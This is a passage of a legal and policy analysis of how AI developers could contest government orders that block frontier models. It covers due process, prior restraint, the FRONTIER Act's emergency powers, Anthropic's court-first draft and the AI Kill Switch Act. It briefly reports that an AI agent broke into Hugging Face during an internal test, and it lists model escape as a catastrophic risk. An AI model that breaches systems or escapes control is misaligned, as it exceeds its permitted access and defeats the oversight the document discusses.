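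The right has two serious limits. First, it only lets a developer try to persuade officials, who can then reissue the same order. Second, it protects only people with property or liberty at stake. Ralls already owned the wind farm companies, and did not lose its rights by failing to seek approval before buying them. A developer with a running model and paying customers is in a similar position, but a first-time applicant has a weaker claim. Mark and Scher explain that an applicant needs a legitimate entitlement to a licence, not just a hope of getting one.

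They advise lawmakers to state when that entitlement begins and to make licences expire unless the developer renews them. This would spare regulators some hearings, but it would also let a hostile regulator wait for a licence to expire instead of justifying a revocation, unless developers could challenge a refusal to renew.

Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food before giving the owner a hearing, and they think courts would probably treat an imminently dangerous model the same way. That seems right for the first days of an order, but it does not justify making a developer wait months to see unclassified test results.

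CFIUS responded to *Ralls* by sending companies "due process letters", which set out its concerns and as much of the unclassified basis for them as it thinks it can share. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) reports that these letters were first really tested in May 2026. Suirui, a Chinese-owned company, had bought Jupiter Systems, whose display technology American defence and intelligence agencies use. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter, and when it did not, the Justice Department sued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) identifies this as the department's first suit to enforce such an order.

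The department argued that the foreign-investment statute sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, so the district court could not consider a due-process defence. The judge disagreed, according to Legis1's summary of the research service's report. A company that the government sues for disobeying an order can therefore raise the defence, but disobeying an order to get a hearing is very risky.

Suirui argued in its defence that the letters had only summarised the government's concerns, without disclosing the unclassified information behind them. The judge thought the government would probably win this point, because Suirui had been given notice and several chances to respond, and had held long exchanges with officials. The judge also put Jupiter under a court-appointed manager, without requiring proof that Suirui had misused its technology. But the government did have to support its claim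 of irreparable harm with evidence.

If higher courts accept summaries in place of evidence, *Ralls* will be much less useful to AI developers. Larkspur might learn from a summary that testers had obtained attack code from its model, but only the test record would show that they had used an old version.

Freshfields, which advises companies on these reviews, concludes that they are unlikely to overturn an unfavourable decision in court. That is probably true of findings about danger. But the ruling was preliminary, and Suirui appealed. Suirui had also repeatedly missed deadlines, and a court would have more sympathy for a developer that had switched off its model within 90 minutes of an order.

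### If a model is speech

The analysis could be very different if the First Amendment protects a model or its outputs, because a release licence may then be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because it lacked three safeguards: any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, a court must decide promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

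Mark and Scher also list clear standards for approval as a safeguard. A licensing law that needed these safeguards could not bar judicial review, because the lack of prompt review would itself make the law unconstitutional.

In the encryption cases of the 1990s, courts came close to applying this to export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code, the version of a program that people can read. The panel objected, among other things, that internal appeals had no firm deadline and that no court could meaningfully review the final decision, both of which are still true of export licensing.

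But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also told courts to consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

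The case against protecting models starts from that second point. Mark and Scher compare software to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something although its lift shafts do not. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably does not protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses trillions of numbers to tell another person anything. This is persuasive for a file of weights but less so for a chatbot, whose function is to produce language. Mark and Scher accept that a model's outputs are probably protected as its users' speech, and that listeners have rights of their own.

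Even if some speech is involved, the *Freedman* safeguards may not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for park permits because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The government would similarly describe an AI licence as a check on what a model can do. Courts have often accepted such arguments for software, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2022 for a law against breaking digital locks and a Texas district court did in 2015 for files used to 3D-print guns.

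The argument works better for some dangers than for others. A rule about whether a model can break into a computer network looks like a rule about conduct, but a rule against explaining how to make a pathogen is harder to separate from speech. Mark and Scher expect that some safety tests would count as regulation of content, which would require the government to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They write that such a showing is rare but possible, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups.

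Who bears the burden of proof is also less certain than *Freedman* suggests. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have required any restraint to be brief and court review to be prompt, but would not have put the burden on the city. They reasoned that a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue. An AI developer has the same incentive, unlike a cinema owner with one disputed film.

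Mark and Scher support restricting dangerous models, so their advice to assume strong speech protection does not reflect a bias toward the industry. They also want Congress to exempt AI licensing rules from public comment, which they consider too slow. Drafters could create that exemption without excluding judicial review, provided they leave the APA's judicial review sections unchanged.

### Two wordings applied to one refusal

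Suppose the regulator refuses Larkspur a licence because of the disputed attack-code test and a classified report that a foreign group plans to use the model against hospitals. Larkspur also suspects that officials dislike its chief executive's politics.

A broad exclusion might read: "No court may review any decision that the Secretary deems to concern national security." A narrow one might read: "No court may review a finding that the Secretary personally made about the plans or abilities of a foreign government or group. A court may review every other part of the decision, including whether this section applies."

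| Larkspur's argument | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|
| The testers used an old version | No review of the mistake, though Larkspur might have a right to see and answer the test record | Ordinary review |
| The intelligence report is wrong | No review | No review |
| The refusal does not concern security | The Secretary decides | The court decides |
| The law does not cover this model | Review only if officials broke a specific prohibition, and perhaps not even then | Ordinary review |
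| Officials punished the company for its politics | Constitutional claim probably survives | Constitutional claim survives |

Under the broad wording, the regulator would not need the intelligence report. The Secretary could deem the test result a security matter, and the mistake about the version would go uncorrected.

The narrow wording would weaken security very little in this case, because a court could reject the test result and still leave Larkspur without a licence. If the regulator had clearly meant to refuse on the intelligence alone, the refusal would stand. Otherwise the court would send the application back, and the model would stay off the market while officials reconsidered.

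The drawbacks would be greater if the two reasons were hard to separate. The regulator might have chosen its test because a spy had described the group's methods, and explaining that choice in court could expose the spy. A cynical regulator could also attach a weakly supported intelligence finding to every refusal. Requiring the Secretary to make each finding personally would discourage this in routine cases, but it would not stop a Secretary who wanted the company to fail.

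## Emergency blocks on a model: order first or court first

When officials believe that a model is about to help cause a disaster, they may have only hours to act. The law can let them order the model switched off and leave the developer to contest the order afterwards, or it can make them persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order first. A draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would require officials to go to court before blocking a model.

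Either design can do harm. Under a court-first law, a dangerous model keeps running for five days if a judge takes that long to approve a justified order. An order-first law lets a regulator block a harmless model by mistake, and if a court takes 60 days to reject the order, the model will permanently lose some of its customers.

### What the Secretary must find

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the order-first power. In the July text, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can stop the model entirely or only some uses of it, such as access for certain customers or without a particular safeguard.

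A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
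- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition would have complicated Anthropic's best argument in June, that weaker public models could do whatever Fable 5 had done. The bill excludes information only if people can find it in much the same form outside general-purpose AI models. Anthropic could have replied that help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and that help from a rival's chatbot is available to anyone. A court would have to reconcile the two phrases.

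The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be close but not the disaster, and a model can pose a risk for years before anyone is hurt. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Secretary could already act well before that point if judges read the definition literally, but Fathom's concern is justified if they give "imminent" its everyday meaning. The drafters should clarify which meaning applies, since the whole power depends on it.

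The power also depends on a computing threshold. A model counts as a frontier model only if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The official in charge of the threshold may raise it but not lower it, so section 8 would not cover a developer that builds an equally dangerous model with less computation.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. The order must describe the dangerous practices, set the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. This would clearly improve on Secretary Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, which gave no factual basis.

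The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for judging the risk, so the Secretary can avoid this duty by not publishing any. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official.

Some warnings would come from auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continually. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

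### From a provisional order to a final one

A full finding takes time, so the Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

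The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knowingly joins in the forbidden activity. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it extends to modified versions of the model, such as a fine-tuned and renamed copy, and to later models trained largely on its outputs or weights.

The Secretary can issue a final order only after making the full written finding and while a provisional order is still in force. The hearing stage must also be over, either because the developer did not ask for a hearing in time or because the Secretary has ruled. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

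The Secretary must lift an order once its conditions are met or the risk has gone. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, though the Secretary can quickly reject repeat applications that contain nothing new. This is a good safeguard against blocks that stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. For example, a company that fixes its model in the fifth month could have an answer two weeks later.

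Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

### One order, day by day

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkspur, whose model is this time already on the market.

| Day | Larkspur asks for a hearing on day 10 | Larkspur does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect | The order takes effect |
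| 10 | Last day to ask | Last day to ask |
| 11 | Larkspur waits for the hearing | The Secretary may issue a final order, and Larkspur may then sue |
| 40 | Last day for the ruling, after which the Secretary may issue a final order and Larkspur may sue | The Secretary may still be waiting |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | The same |
| 101 | The final order is still in force | A final order issued on day 11 lapses unless renewed |
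| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses unless renewed | Any renewal from day 101 is still running |

Larkspur would do better to apply at once. A provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing ruling if that comes before day 45. If Larkspur applies on day 1, the Secretary must rule by day 31, and the order lapses by day 38 unless a final order replaces it.

The Secretary also has a reason to rule on time. Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order without ruling, and the provisional order still ends on day 45. The export rules give the Under Secretary no such incentive, because an order stays in force however long the Under Secretary takes to decide an appeal.

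At the hearing, the Secretary must show Larkspur any technical assessment and all the information behind the order. Larkspur could then discover, for example, that the testers had used an old version of its model. The Secretary must also prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but the federal rules for suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the hearing officer adopted that definition, the Secretary could win without showing that the danger was more likely than not.

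The hearing is an internal appeal, since the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final ruling. A ruling for Larkspur would not automatically end the order. The order would still have up to seven days to run, and the Secretary could technically issue a final order, because the bill requires only a ruling, whichever side it favors. The separate duty to lift an order when the risk is absent should prevent this, but it would be simpler for the bill to end the order if the developer wins.

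### An order that may never reach a judge

Under section 8, a provisional order is not final agency action, and no court may review or suspend it until the Secretary issues a final order. After that, a court can consider both orders. If the Secretary lifts the provisional order or lets it lapse, courts cannot review it through the ordinary route.

The June export order lasted 18 days. A provisional order could have kept Fable 5 off the market for just as long, and no court would ever have had the power to hear an ordinary challenge to it. Legion, the customer that sued in June, would also have been barred, because the bar limits the court's jurisdiction and therefore affects every claimant. A Secretary with a weak case could use the 45 days to extract concessions from a developer and then let the order expire.

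A provisional order that lapses would leave little public record, because the Secretary is required to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congress would know about it, since four committees must receive a copy of every order within three days.

The sponsors have a reasonable argument for the delay. A judge asked to suspend an order on day 2 would have to decide on whatever evidence officials had collected by then, perhaps while engineers were still testing the model. But 45 days is a long time to wait. Aviation regulators can also ground an operator before any review, but an outside board can examine the claimed emergency within days.

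The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. It is unclear who could enforce that limit. If officials impose a restriction on imminent-risk grounds without following section 8, a later subsection makes the restriction unenforceable and gives the developer a right to sue. Larkspur could argue that a repeat order breaks section 8, so it can sue under that subsection. The government would answer that the ban on reviewing provisional orders is more specific and excepts only constitutional claims. The government's reading seems slightly stronger, but Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence allowing a developer to challenge a repeat order immediately.

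The constitutional exception preserves only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish Larkspur for its chief executive's politics. A court might still hear that claim, because *Webster v. Doe* requires Congress to speak clearly when it bars constitutional claims. But the government could argue that Congress did so by preserving some constitutional claims and barring all other review. The sponsors could avoid this dispute by preserving "any claim under the Constitution".

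An executive prosecuted for ignoring a provisional order that later lapsed would have a good argument that the order could not be used to prove the crime. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a deportation order in this way when the defendants had been denied any court review of it. The Court had earlier let Congress stop defendants from challenging wartime price controls at their criminal trials, in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because they could have challenged the controls beforehand in a special court.

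### A hearing or a quicker route to court

Larkspur can give up its hearing to try to reach a judge sooner. If it does not apply for a hearing, the Secretary may issue a final order from day 11, and Larkspur could sue that day.

But the Secretary does not have to. A confident Secretary might issue a final order quickly, while one with a weak case could wait until day 45. So the tactic is least likely to work against weak orders, which are the ones that most deserve a challenge. Larkspur would also lose its early look at the evidence and its chance to make the Secretary justify the order. Requesting a hearing immediately looks like the better choice for most developers, unless they already know the evidence and expect a final order whatever they say.

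Once there is a final order, only the federal district court in Washington can hear the case. It must set a schedule within ten days of the filing but has no deadline for judgment. The loser has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

Filing the case does not suspend the order, and getting a stay may be unusually hard. Section 8 lets the court "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would require the judge to decide the case before granting temporary relief. A court might instead ask whether the order is probably unlawful, but the text offers little support for that reading.

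This matters because a final order lasts only 90 days and a judgment could easily take longer. A renewal counts as a new final order, so Larkspur could keep challenging the block, but it might have to answer new reasons each time.

Larkspur also could not ignore a final order and then challenge it when the government sued. Section 8 bars courts from re-examining a final order in an enforcement case, although Suirui was allowed to argue unfair process as a defense to enforcement in the foreign-investment case. A developer that wants to challenge an order must obey it and bring its own lawsuit.

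### Would section 8 have stopped the June order?

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. The clause looks like a response to the export order against Anthropic, but it might not have stopped that order.

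Suppose section 8 had been in force in June and Fable 5 had taken enough computing power to qualify. The export order plainly limited the model's deployment, which under the bill includes making it available to customers abroad. The dispute would have been about the government's ground for the order, because Lutnick cited rules on foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, neither of which mentions catastrophic risk. The government would have said that section 8 therefore did not apply.

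Anthropic could have argued that the real reason counts, because the clause covers action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. David Sacks said publicly that the flaw could help make a cyber weapon, which is one of the listed dangers. Courts sometimes look behind an official explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason appeared contrived.

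Even so, Anthropic would have needed evidence that officials feared more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would have had to argue in court that the government thought its product could cause a catastrophe, while telling customers that the flaw was minor. Those positions are consistent, because officials could have feared a catastrophe even if the flaw was minor, but few companies preparing to sell shares would want to take both. The argument would have failed if officials were mainly worried about a partner's links to China.

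The clause would still have improved Anthropic's position, because it gives the developer its own right to sue. Anthropic would not have needed the APA, so the export exemption would not have blocked its claim. It still could not have been sure of winning.

The sponsors describe the clause in the same limited way. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents section 8 as the only way to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Perversely, officials who think a model could kill 1,000 people must follow section 8, with its written reasons and time limits, but if they think it could injure 20, they can still use export controls, which require neither.

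Congress could prevent this by applying the clause to any order that takes a frontier model away from the American public, whatever the stated reason, but that could obstruct ordinary consumer-protection cases. A more modest rule would require officials to give written reasons whenever they restrict a frontier model under any law. Developers could then at least test whether the stated reason was the real one.

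### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not halt a model by itself, even after finding an imminent danger, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. It would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to order the suspension. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

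That ban seems broader than the exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act, because the press accounts do not tie it to the government's reason for acting. It would probably have been a better defence against the June order. The government could still have argued that requiring an export licence is not the same as suspending a model, but Anthropic could have replied that it had to switch both models off for everyone that evening.

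Like the House bill, the draft sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but it covers fewer dangers. According to press accounts, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. The House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If those accounts are right, a judge could not suspend a model for helping someone make a nerve agent, however many people it might kill. That omission is hard to defend, and adding chemical weapons would not weaken the court's role.

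Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the draft's damage threshold is high and that Anthropic, which wrote it, is a company the law would regulate. Anthropic lost two of its models for 18 days, which gives it an obvious interest in making them harder to switch off, but also a legitimate reason to want a judge involved.

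Anthropic replied that the draft gives the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". It said the proposal followed its published policy framework and mentioned the draft's requirements for testing and independent evaluation. This describes the bill fairly but does not answer the concern about speed. The draft would also override some state laws on AI risk, and Anthropic later said it would rewrite that part, according to The Next Web.

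### How quickly can a judge act?

Courts can move fast when the government asks them to. In October 2002 the Justice Department asked a federal judge in San Francisco to end a lockout that had closed West Coast ports, and that same day the judge ordered them to reopen. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to go to court over products it considers imminently hazardous, and the Commerce Department must ask a court to suspend a satellite licence.

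An AI case could be harder. Anyone can see that a port is closed, but a judge might need several hours with experts to understand why a particular way around a safeguard is dangerous. The evidence might be secret, or so technical that the government's own testers disagree about it. If the judge refused to block the model, it would keep running while the government appealed.

Uncertainty also favors the government under the House bill, because a final order needs only a rational explanation. Under a court-first law, the government has to persuade the judge before the model stops, so uncertainty keeps the model running. The amount of proof required could therefore matter more than whether the order or the court review comes first. If the government needed only a reasonable suspicion, it would probably get most of its orders, but if it had to prove an imminent catastrophe by clear and convincing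 evidence, it might get almost none, because nobody can offer that kind of proof about an event that has not happened.

The press accounts of Anthropic's draft do not describe the standard of proof, a deadline for the judge or any way for the government to act without first alerting the developer. A workable version would need all three. It should let the government reach a judge at night and obtain a temporary order on limited evidence, with a fuller hearing a few days later.

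Congress could also combine the two designs. American officials can start emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a judge's approval, but they must apply to a court within seven days. A similar AI law would still let the Secretary stop Larkspur's model immediately, but the order would expire after seven days unless a judge had extended it. Larkspur would not have to wait up to 45 days for a hearing outside the department.

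The main drawback of the combined design is that officials and engineers would have to prepare a court case in the same week as they investigated the danger. A rushed case might also fail where a better-prepared one would have succeeded. A judge could ease these problems by extending the order for another week in return for a promise of specific test results. On balance, the combined design seems a better starting point than either proposal, provided the judge can see the secret evidence.

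### The Senate talks and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two other proposals would let the government stop models. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating one of them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. On 14 September there was still no public text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

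Rozen (2026) first reported the Senate talks in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. In Stan's account of the talks, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models and the company could challenge that decision in federal court, which suggests an order-first design. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

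The Senate draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would let officials act before an emergency, as Fathom wants. Developers would need to know whether they could contest a finding that their steps were unreasonable, or only a later decision to block the model.

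The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After hearing from the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a company to slow its system or turn it off, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

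The bill might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it also covers internal use. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of that act, responded to the same breach by asking for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

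Broadband Breakfast's account of the kill switch bill mentions no special rules on court review. If there are none, the APA's default rules would apply, and they would give developers more court review than the FRONTIER Act does. A shutdown order would almost certainly be final agency action, so the developer could sue on the first day and ask for a stay under the usual test. An injured customer could sue too.

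| Proposal | Who can stop a model | When a court can step in |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before the model stops |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, with details unsettled | After a block, if the company sues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Probably at once, under the APA |

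If Congress passed both House bills, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar Homeland Security from ordering a shutdown over an imminent catastrophic risk unless the kill switch law expressly referred to section 8. A developer facing such an order could immediately argue that the wrong department had issued it, and a court might have to decide the question during an emergency.

Neither House bill has advanced far. Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, though he wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass by January must be reintroduced. Democrats will hold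 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

The text of section 8 may also change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal law would. Her office had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July bill remained the latest full text of the emergency power.

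## Time limits on challenges, rulings and orders

A right to challenge an order is of little use if the court rules after the model has become obsolete. Four time limits affect how useful the right is, and they protect different people.

The first time limit sets how long a developer has to file a challenge. It protects the regulator, along with rivals and customers who need to know whether a decision will stand. A developer that misses the deadline usually loses the right to challenge, however strong its case.

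Another time limit protects the applicant by restricting how long the regulator can spend on an application or an internal appeal. If the regulator misses the deadline, the law may treat the application as granted (deemed approval) or refused (deemed refusal). If the law does neither, the applicant has to ask a court to order a decision.

A deadline for the court or tribunal to rule protects whoever is losing out while the case continues, which is the developer if the order is in force and the public if a judge has wrongly suspended it. Legislators rarely specify what happens if a judge misses the deadline, perhaps because the delay is not a good reason for either side to win.

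Finally, the order itself may have a fixed life. This protects the developer, because the order lapses unless the regulator acts again.

In the table, a dash means the scheme sets no fixed limit of its own. Deadlines for internal appeals appear under the regulator because it decides those appeals.

| Scheme | To file a challenge | Regulator to decide | Outside reviewer to rule | Order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
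| US export controls | 45 days | 90 days on a licence | — | — |
| Chinese export licences | Usually 60 days | 45 working days on a licence, usually 60 days on an appeal | — | — |
| British export licences | 28 days | Target of 30 working days on an appeal | — | — |
| US satellite licences | 21 days | 60 days on a licence | — | — |
| EU request to withdraw a model | Two months and ten days | — | — | — |
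| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | 10 days | 30 days on the hearing | — | 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | — | 14 days on a request to lift it | — | 90 days, renewable |
| US aviation emergency orders | 48 hours on the emergency, 10 days on the order | — | 5 days on the emergency, 60 days on the order | — |
| US emergency electricity orders | 30 days | 30 days | — | Usually 90 days, renewable |

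Only the aviation scheme limits how long an outside reviewer can take. The export rules are the most lopsided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets no fixed deadline for the Under Secretary to decide an appeal, but the Under Secretary will not ordinarily accept evidence that arrives more than 30 days after the company files the appeal. If Larkspur fixed its model in the third month of an appeal, it might have no right to add the new test results.

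### Aviation: five days, then sixty

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates it issues for aircraft designs, factories, airlines and pilots. In ordinary cases, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, the holder can keep operating until the case ends. But if the FAA declares an emergency, its order takes effect immediately.

Under the aviation statute in the U.S. Code (2020), the holder then has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency that requires the order to apply immediately, it must suspend the order while the rest of the case continues.

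The holder has ten days to appeal the order, and the Board must issue its final decision within 60 days of the filing. A holder that misses the 48-hour deadline can therefore still appeal but loses the chance of a quick suspension. After the Board's final order, there are 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, according to Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 1153*.

Before 2000, the law had only the 60-day limit. Once the FAA told the Board that there was an emergency, the order stayed in force throughout the appeal, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2009) show. Pilots' unions and airline associations supported the 2000 change because holders had no way to contest the FAA's claim of an emergency, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*.

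This scheme is a useful model for AI because it separates whether an order must apply now from whether it is right, and the first question needs much less evidence. Besides individual pilots, the current rule in the eCFR covers type certificates, which approve an aircraft design. Suspending a type certificate is fairly close to suspending an AI model.

If the same deadlines applied to a provisional order against Larkspur, the company would have to contest the emergency by day 2 and would get an answer by day 7. If it appealed the order on day 10, it would get a decision by day 70. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have ended by then, but an independent body would have looked at the emergency more than a month before it ended.

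The five-day review is limited, however. A judge employed by the Board decides it without a hearing, based on the holder's petition and the FAA's written reply, though the judge can ask both sides for more information (CustomsMobile reproduces the rule). Written evidence may be enough when an inspector has found cracked parts. It would be much harder to decide on paper whether a new way around an AI model's safeguards is dangerous, and a cautious judge would probably leave the order in place. Five days would still be long enough to catch an obvious mistake, such as an order based on tests of the wrong version of the model.

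### When the regulator is late

The satellite rules come close to deemed approval, which puts the most pressure on a slow regulator. There is evidence that even much milder deadlines can affect the quality of decisions.

The evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs can go on sale in the United States. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees. In return, it had to review nine out of ten applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for other drugs. If the agency missed a deadline, the drug was not automatically approved, but tens of millions of dollars in fees were at risk.

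*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After review deadlines took effect, approvals clustered just before them. The approval rate for priority drugs still under review was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

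The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after they went on sale. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of later needing a new black-box warning, the most serious kind of safety label, as drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were about 6.9 times as high, though that estimate is imprecise because such withdrawals are rare.

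A rush at the end of the review might explain this. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors found that the agency hurried to finish drug labels. But the researchers could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so an unmeasured difference between the drugs may account for some of the effect. FDA officials had also disputed an earlier study of the deadlines by Carpenter and two coauthors. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got useful drugs sooner.

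An AI regulator in a hurry could likewise approve Larkspur's model before its testers had finished, or refuse the licence just to meet the deadline. The drug study can't show how often such refusals happen, because it left out the drugs that the FDA did not approve.

A deemed refusal keeps a product off the market if the regulator misses its deadline. It can also help the applicant by giving it a decision to challenge in court. Under the Federal Power Act, for example, someone who objects to an emergency order from the Department of Energy must first ask the department to reconsider. If the department does not act within 30 days, the objector can treat the request as denied and sue.

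Michigan did this in 2025, after the Department of Energy ordered a coal-fired power plant in the state to stay open. The state filed its case on 24 July, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Four days later, the department issued a notice confirming that the requests to reconsider had been denied by operation of law (Department of Energy, 2025). There is no equivalent for an exporter waiting for the Under Secretary's answer.

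The drawback is that when a regulator stays silent, a court has no reasons to review. A sensible rule for AI would let the developer sue once the deadline passed and require the regulator to give its reasons within, say, two weeks of the lawsuit. The court could then order the regulator to decide if it still had not done so.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act from July sets no deadline for deciding licence applications from the outside organisations that would assess the largest developers. Developers' duty to hire one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with room for the work, or later for a company that has only just grown large enough. A slow or unwilling official could therefore postpone the whole system of assessments by not answering applications. An applicant could probably sue over the delay, but without a deadline in the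 statute it might not get a quick answer.

### How much of a model's life an order uses up

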